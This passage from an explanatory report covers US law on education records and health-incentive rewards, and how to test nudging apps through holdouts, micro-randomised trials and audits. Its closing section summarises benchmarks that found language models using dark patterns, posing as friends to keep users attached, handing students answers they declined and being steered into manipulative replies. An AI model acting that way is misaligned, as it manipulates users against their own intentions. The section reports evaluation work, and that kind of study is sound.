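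FERPA, the federal law on education records, covers Tess. Her parents can see her records and ask the school to correct them. But the school can share them with a vendor without her parents' consent if the vendor does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school keeps direct control over how the vendor handles the records. FERPA restricts what the vendor can then do with the record of her mistakes, but it doesn't regulate the points, the streak or the timing of the reminder.

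### American limits on rewards for health

American law regulates the size of Victor's reward more closely than the messages that go with it. If he is insured through his job, federal rules generally limit rewards for meeting a health standard to 30 percent of the cost of covering him, or 50 percent for programmes to reduce smoking. A lower copayment counts towards the limit. Suppose his plan costs $9,000 a year, of which he pays $1,500 and his employer pays the rest. The limit is then $2,700, so refusing could leave him worse off by that amount, nearly twice his own share of the premium.

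If a patient's condition makes the standard unreasonably difficult or medically inadvisable to meet, the rules require the plan to offer a reasonable alternative or waive the standard. For example, a patient whose low blood sugar makes a walking target unsafe could earn the discount another way. This requirement generally doesn't apply to a scheme that pays people for attending a class, whatever the result.

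Disability law adds a different test, under which an employer may ask health questions as part of a wellness programme only if answering is voluntary. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law at work, decided that a programme could still be voluntary with incentives of up to 30 percent. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued. In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), a federal court held that the agency had not adequately justified that number. The agency had borrowed it from insurance rules with another purpose, without showing that people could realistically refuse. The court struck out the incentive rules with effect from the start of 2019.

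In January 2021 the agency proposed allowing only trivial incentives, such as a water bottle, for many programmes, but it withdrew the proposal within weeks. That left employers without a federal figure for how much they could offer before answering was no longer voluntary. The court required the agency to explain why 30 percent was not coercive, but did not rule that it was. It was still right to ask whether someone on an ordinary wage could afford to say no. This protection would not apply if Victor bought his insurance himself, because it concerns what employers ask their workers.

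Another set of rules limits gifts to patients in federal programmes such as Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. A provider may not offer these patients anything it should know is likely to influence their choice of provider. The government's health inspectors tolerate gifts worth up to $15 each and $75 a year, but not cash or anything close to it. A 2020 rule also lets some health organisations give patients useful tools and services, but not cash, up to an annual limit that began at $500 and rises with inflation.

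Larger payments are sometimes possible. In 2022 the inspectors issued a favourable opinion on a smartphone programme that rewards people in addiction treatment with up to $200 a month and $599 a year. The money goes onto a debit card that blocks some purchases. The inspectors were satisfied partly because the programme followed a research-based treatment protocol and was unlikely to steer patients towards a particular clinic.

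These limits would not apply while Victor has private insurance. If he moved to Medicaid, his clinic could give him a $15 pillbox but would take a legal risk by giving him $20 in cash for every good week. The rules are meant to stop providers from paying to attract patients and running up public costs, so they restrict a generous payment that he fully understands but not how often the clinic's software may remind him what a stroke would do to his family.

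## How to test a deployed scheme

Victor's insurer could comply with every one of these rules and still not know whether its coach helps him. It would know how often he opens his pill bottle, because the software needs that number to run. But the insurer has to plan a test, preferably before the launch, to learn whether he is healthier or whether he would want the coach if he understood it.

### A ladder of outcomes

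A scheme can succeed in five ways, which form a rough ladder from the easiest to measure to the hardest.

| Rung | For Tess | For Victor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of the app | She opens the tutor four days a week | He reads and answers the coach's texts |
| 2. Target behaviour | She works through problems herself | He takes his tablets as agreed |
| 3. The result that matters | She can solve similar problems on paper | His blood sugar is under control, without dangerous lows |
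| 4. Persistence | She can still solve them after the points stop | He still takes his tablets after the coach and the discount end |
| 5. Considered approval | She is glad of the scheme once she knows how it works | He is too |

A scheme can improve an early outcome, such as how often people walk, without improving a later one, such as their health. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons. The change in behaviour may be too small to affect health. The designers may be wrong that the early outcome leads to the later one. Or people may compensate, for example by taking a walk when the app suggests it and then walking less in the evening. The statin trials suggest a fourth reason, which is that paying people to open a pill bottle can make opening it a less reliable sign that they took the tablet.

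There is particularly little evidence on whether behaviour changes last. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine* (Taniar, King and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 studies and lists short study periods among the main gaps. Several of the studies that sent people messages found little evidence that the changes lasted.

Approval doesn't depend on the other rungs in the same way. Victor may like a coach that hasn't improved his blood sugar, or resent one that has kept him out of hospital, so a test has to measure both his health and his opinion of the coach.

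### A group without the incentives

The basic design is a holdout, a randomly chosen group that doesn't get the incentives. Suppose the insurer randomly assigns one new member in five to a version with the pill bottle and a plain breakfast text, but no score or tailored messages. After a year it measures everyone's blood sugar. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would explain must come from the score and the tailored messages.

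The insurer has to include everyone it assigned in the analysis, even people who quit in the first week, since they may be the ones the coach didn't help. If half the members ignore the coach, the average effect will be about half the effect on those who use it. This smaller effect is harder to detect, but it is a fair estimate of what offering the coach achieves.

Members of the holdout group shouldn't lose money because of a random draw, so the insurer could give them the average discount regardless of what they do. The test would then measure the combined effect of tying the discount to a score and sending tailored messages, but not the effect of the money by itself.

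In a school, assigning whole classes is usually better, because pupils who sit together will compare points. The holdout classes should get the same practice time and exercises. Otherwise, the school might credit the points with an improvement that came from extra practice.

### Randomising each message

A holdout shows whether a whole package works, but not which messages work or when. For that, researchers use a micro-randomised trial, in which software decides at random, again and again for each person, whether to send something. Murphy (2015), in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth*, proposed the design while working on HeartSteps, the walking app. The first version of HeartSteps used fixed odds instead of the bandit algorithm it got later. Qian and colleagues describe how the trial worked:

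1. Each participant chose five times a day when a suggestion might suit them, around moments such as lunch and the evening commute.
2. At each of these times, the phone checked whether a suggestion made sense. It sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving, was already walking, or had switched suggestions off for a few hours.
3. Otherwise, the software picked at random. It had a 30 percent chance of suggesting a walk of two to five minutes, a 30 percent chance of suggesting a minute or two of movement to break up sitting, and a 40 percent chance of sending nothing.
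4. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.
5. The researchers compared the half-hours that followed a suggestion with those that didn't.

The researchers set the odds based on a pilot. They had meant to send two suggestions a day, but about one a day went unseen because people left their phones in bags and coat pockets. The researchers therefore raised the average to three so that people would see two.

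Each moment has two possible step counts, Y(1) if the software sends a suggestion and Y(0) if it doesn't. The effect of the suggestion is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both counts for the same person at the same moment. But because whether the software sends a suggestion is random, the average count after a suggestion minus the average count after none is a fair estimate of the average effect.

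Each participant had up to 210 such moments over 42 days, so the trial could be small. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) explains that the researchers needed only 32 people because the analysis compares each person with themselves at other times, as well as with other people. If suggestions were possible only 70 percent of the time, 32 people would still provide about 4,700 random draws.

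*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports a trial of 44 adults in which a suggestion raised the step count over the next half-hour by 14 percent, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253. Qian and colleagues report an interval from just below zero to about 31 percent. Walking suggestions added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. The lack of effect isn't surprising, since stretching your arms doesn't add steps and the trial didn't measure stretching.

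The effect also faded quickly. Qian and colleagues estimate that a suggestion raised the step count by 66 percent on the first day and by 16 percent halfway through the study. Their fitted line averages above 50 percent over the first week, so a company that tested its messages for only a week would have greatly overestimated their lasting effect. The line reaches zero after about four weeks and then turns negative. The negative values probably come from fitting a straight line to the data, but the suggestions may well have had very little effect by then.

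Even the average effect is small over a whole day. Three suggestions that each add 35 steps add 105 in total, or about a minute of walking. The total is lower if people compensated by walking less later.

A micro-randomised trial also largely misses harm that builds up over many messages. If two weeks of suggestions have made Victor sick of his phone, he will be sick of it whether or not the software sends something at a given moment, so his irritation hardly shows in the comparison. Qian and colleagues point out that the estimated effect depends on the schedule people have been on. The same message could work when the app sends one every other day and do nothing when it sends four a day. They treat micro-randomised trials as a way to improve the parts of a scheme, and recommend an ordinary randomised trial afterwards to test the whole.

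Some features also have to stay the same for months before anyone can judge them. In BariFit, a programme for people who had undergone weight-loss surgery, researchers wanted to know whether having about one day a week without a step goal would lead people to walk more over four months. They assigned each participant to one policy at the start, because they couldn't measure the value of regular rest days in a single afternoon. Streaks are similar, since their effect depends on what the person did on previous days.

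### Taking the scheme away

Measuring persistence requires stopping the scheme. BE ACTIVE stopped its games and payments for everyone at once. A company that plans to keep its scheme running could instead stop it for a random subset of users and keep measuring.

The simplest plan is to form three groups at the start. One never gets the incentives, one gets them for six months, and one gets them for a year. Suppose the scheme encourages walking, and after nine months the group without incentives averages 5,500 steps a day and the group still getting them averages 6,000. If the group whose incentives stopped at six months averages 5,900, most of the effect has lasted without them. If it averages 5,500, the effect has faded, and if it averages 5,200, the scheme has probably weakened people's own reasons for walking.

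The company should form these groups at the start because many people will have quit by month six. If it waited until then to divide the remaining users, it could still compare those who lost the incentives with those who kept them. But it couldn't fairly compare either with the first group, which includes many people of the kind who quit.

Users should know in advance that the incentives may stop. Otherwise, some will be upset at losing a 180-day streak, and their reaction will affect the results. The experiment shouldn't remove a plain reminder that someone relies on to take a vital medicine.

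Withdrawing the scheme also provides some of the best evidence of considered approval. After three months without it, the company can ask people whether they want it back, with neither answer preselected. By then they have lived with and without the scheme, and they no longer have a streak to protect. If Joan says no, the company learns that she kept her streak for some reason other than wanting one.

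### How many people a test needs

Tests of whole schemes need many more people than HeartSteps did. PEARL compared groups of about 1,950 people, and the standard error of the difference between two groups was about 82 steps. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. These figures can be used to estimate how many people a similar trial would need to detect a difference of 150 steps, about what PEARL found between adaptive and random messages.

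1. By the usual rule, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there is no real difference, this happens by chance 5 percent of the time.
2. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total.
3. With a standard error of 82, the smallest difference the trial can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 82, or about 230 steps.
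4. To detect 150 steps, the standard error has to fall to 150 ÷ 2.8, or about 53.6.
5. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the trial needs (82 ÷ 53.6)², or about 2.34, times as many.

As a single formula:

people per arm = 1,950 × (2.8 × 82 ÷ 150)² ≈ 4,600

With only 1,950 people per arm, a true difference of 150 steps would reach significance about 45 percent of the time. We would therefore often see an uncertain result like PEARL's at two months even if the algorithm worked.

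The 4,600 are people with usable data. PEARL analysed 57 percent of those it randomised, and at that rate a trial would need to enrol about 8,000 per arm. Detecting a difference half as large, 75 steps, would quadruple both sample sizes.

Assigning whole classes further raises the number of pupils needed, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar scores. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes and each class has 25 pupils, the trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, times as many pupils as it would if they were assigned one by one. One school can't run such a trial, but a large district or a vendor such as Duolingo can.

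### Measuring autonomy

Testers can measure autonomy only indirectly. They can ask people how free they feel and why they stay in the scheme, or observe what people do when they can easily leave, but each method misses something different.

Researchers have already developed questionnaires based on self-determination theory. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) applies the theory to technology. Its model, METUX, separates several levels at which a product can meet or frustrate people's psychological needs, including the interface, the task and the person's life as a whole. Tess might enjoy choosing the tutor's colours, feel pressured by her daily target, and notice no difference in the rest of her life. If her school asked only whether she feels in control when using the app, she might say yes because of the colours, and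 the school would not learn about the pressure she feels from the target.

*Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* found that students whose needs were better met by a learning tool's interface and tasks also did better on engagement, learning and well-being. This is a reason to take the scales seriously, although students who are doing well may simply feel better about the software. But the scales measure only "the feeling of having volition and choice", as *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres* puts it, and Tess could have that feeling while an algorithm steered her.

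People's reasons for continuing are often more revealing. One of the METUX questionnaires asks why people take up a technology, with answers ranging from enjoyment and personal importance to guilt and outside pressure. A company could also ask why they keep using it. If Joan says she is still learning useful Spanish, her app is serving her goal, but if she says she can't face losing her 200-day streak, the app should help her stop. However, people don't always know their reasons, and most prefer to give one that sounds respectable.

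A tester can also ask people whether they regret the time they spent, ideally some months later and including those who left. But Victor can't regret that messages exploited his anxiety if he never found out, and Tess may hate practising now and be grateful at 25. Engineers use the word differently. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, explain that an algorithm's regret is the gap between the total it scored on its reward signal and the total it would have scored by always making the best choice. A company could therefore truthfully report "low regret" even if its users regret the time they spent.

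Informed re-consent comes closer to the philosophical idea of autonomy. After six months, the coach could show Victor a summary of what it has done, such as "We sent you 41 messages about your family because you respond to them faster", and ask whether he wants to continue. To find out how much members' agreement depends on not knowing these details, the insurer could give a random half of them only a general notice. Suppose 90 percent continue after the notice and 70 percent after the full summary. About one member in five would then have stayed only because they didn't know what the coach was doing. If the two figures were the same, members might have understood the summary and approved, or they might not have read it, so the insurer should check their understanding with a short question.

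The opt-out rate means little if leaving is a nuisance. A company could add a one-tap exit to the messages it sends a random group and see how many more people leave. If 4 percent normally leave in a month and 13 percent do with the new button, up to 9 percent had been staying because leaving was a nuisance. Some of them may have left only because the button prompted them to think of leaving. In Victor's case, the insurer would also have to let people keep the discount for a while after leaving, or it would mostly learn who needs the money.

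Opt-out rates need a comparison group too. Lee and colleagues report that 13.5 percent of the control group in PEARL withdrew, compared with about 10.6 percent of the people who got messages. The control group had no messages to object to, and may have left because they had joined a study of messages and never received one.

### The people who don't answer

All the questionnaires have the weakness that many people don't answer them. In PEARL's control group, only 17.9 percent answered the exit survey. Suppose that 28 percent of an app's users answer, as in PEARL overall, and that 78 percent of those approve of it. Those who answered and approve make up 22 percent of all users (0.28 × 0.78), so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 22 percent, if everyone who didn't answer disapproves, to 94 percent, if they all approve. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't show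 where.

A company can get better evidence by surveying a few hundred users chosen at random, including people who left, and working to reach nearly all of them. It could phone them or pay them for their time. A high response rate among 300 randomly chosen people is better evidence about users in general than a low response rate among 10,000.

Long studies can lose people in less obvious ways. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes HeartSteps II, a year-long trial in which participants were asked to wear a Fitbit for at least ten hours a day. A later analysis, *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, used data from ten of the participants, chosen partly because less than 40 percent of their data was missing. That is reasonable for a detailed model of how motivation changes from day to day, but people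 who cooperate that well for a year are probably a poor guide to those who stop wearing the Fitbit.

### What an outside auditor could check

A company that tests its own scheme has a stake in the result. An outside body, such as a university team hired by a school district, could check most of what matters if it had access to the company's systems.

A tester would start by reading the reward signal in the code, since a sales brochure may describe something else. The tester would check how long after each message the software measures the response, what it records when someone stops responding, and whether complaints affect the reward. If the algorithm treats silence as neutral and counts only the two hours after each message, its reward includes little penalty for wearing people out.

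Next, the auditor would pull the messages sent to people who are easy to hurt, such as patients with high depression scores or pupils who are far behind. It should read each person's messages in the order they arrived to notice repetition. For a coach that writes its own messages, the auditor also needs to pose as a user. It could say that the medication makes it shaky, or that it wants to cancel, and see what the coach does over the next week.

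Checking whether the scheme harms a subgroup is harder because it requires many more users. If one user in ten has symptoms of depression, detecting a 150-step effect among them takes 4,600 of them per arm, and so 46,000 users per arm. Only the largest companies have that many. Looking at 20 subgroups will also produce about one "significant" difference by chance, so the auditor should name a few groups before seeing the data. In a smaller scheme, the auditor can look for large harms and read the complaints.

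An auditor needs only a phone and a stopwatch to test how hard a scheme is to leave. The auditor joins with an ordinary account, then leaves, and records how many steps and minutes each took. A week later, the auditor should check that the messages have stopped. If joining took 40 seconds but leaving took nine minutes and a phone call, the company's low opt-out rate is weak evidence that people are happy with the scheme.

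Finally, the auditor would compare the company's own metrics with what happened to users. Suppose a language app ran 50 experiments last year that measured both daily use and learning. In most of them, the two probably moved together or not at all, so the auditor would focus on features that raised use but lowered learning. If the company kept eight out of ten such features, that would be better evidence of its real goal than any mission statement. If the company never measured learning, that would also be evidence about its goal.

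### Who does this now

The Peterson Health Technology Institute evaluates digital health tools in the United States. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Launches New Digital Diabetes Evaluation Centered on GLP-1s and CGMs*, reports that in March 2024 the institute assessed eight well-known diabetes tools that combined ordinary blood-sugar meters with remote coaching, and concluded that they raised spending without lowering blood sugar by a clinically meaningful amount. It plans to publish a new evaluation in 2027 of tools that work with continuous glucose monitors and newer drugs. Victor's insurer should look for this kind of evidence before buying a coach. But an evaluation of clinical results and costs can't show whether a tool got its results by frightening people, or whether those people would choose it again.

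Other researchers test the language models behind tutors and coaches. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025) uses 660 prompts to draw out dark patterns, designs that manipulate users against their own intentions. Three of the 14 models tested also judged the replies. On average, the models showed a dark pattern in 48 percent of conversations. They posed as a friend to keep users attached in 77 percent of the conversations designed to test for this, with a range from 41 to 97 percent. The prompts were meant to provoke this behaviour, so ordinary users would see less of it, and companies have since replaced these models. The test also doesn't cover nagging, which Kran and colleagues say could appear in apps that send notifications.

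*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured whether 25 models support people's ability to shape their own futures. In one part, which is close to Tess's situation, a simulated student asks for help with a problem and says that she doesn't want the answer. Each reply starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the answer and four for not asking guiding questions. The models averaged 33.5 percent. They typically explained the method in detail and then gave the answer anyway.

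Scores can also drop sharply when a company updates its model. On a test of whether models decline to act as a user's partner or close friend, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 percent. A tutoring company that switched between them might unintentionally change how its tutor treats lonely children, so it should repeat its tests after every update.

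A single reply can't show how a conversation develops. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 simulated conversations with ten recent models. The models did worst in learning and skill development, where they avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3 percent of tests. One model began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended by writing the whole essay. The models were also 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer small steps to try alone when the user was a teenager rather than an adult, though a tutor ought to offer them more often to teenagers.

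*CogManip* (2026) scores both how far a simulated user's views shift over a conversation and how manipulative the model's strategy is. The second score is essential because views can shift a great deal without manipulation. For example, Victor might stop fearing his tablets after his coach correctly explains what caused his dizzy spell.

All of these tests use simulated users, so none establishes what happens to real ones. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to treat their scores as targets, which is sensible because proxy measures tend to become less reliable when developers optimize for them.

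The bigger gap is that the benchmarks test models, while Tess and Victor use products, to which a company has added its own hidden instructions, a memory of past conversations, and a system for sending notifications. Kran and colleagues say they could not systematically test these hidden instructions, which appear to matter a great deal. Built In, a technology website, reports that most chatbots tested on a benchmark called HumaneBench behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into manipulative replies. So a coach could manipulate Victor even if the model behind it had passed every public test.

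Outsiders also can't see the reward signal, the message logs or the results of a company's experiments unless the company shares them. Victor and Tess's mother have no way to obtain these. Victor's insurer and Tess's school district do, because they can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't give an auditor access.
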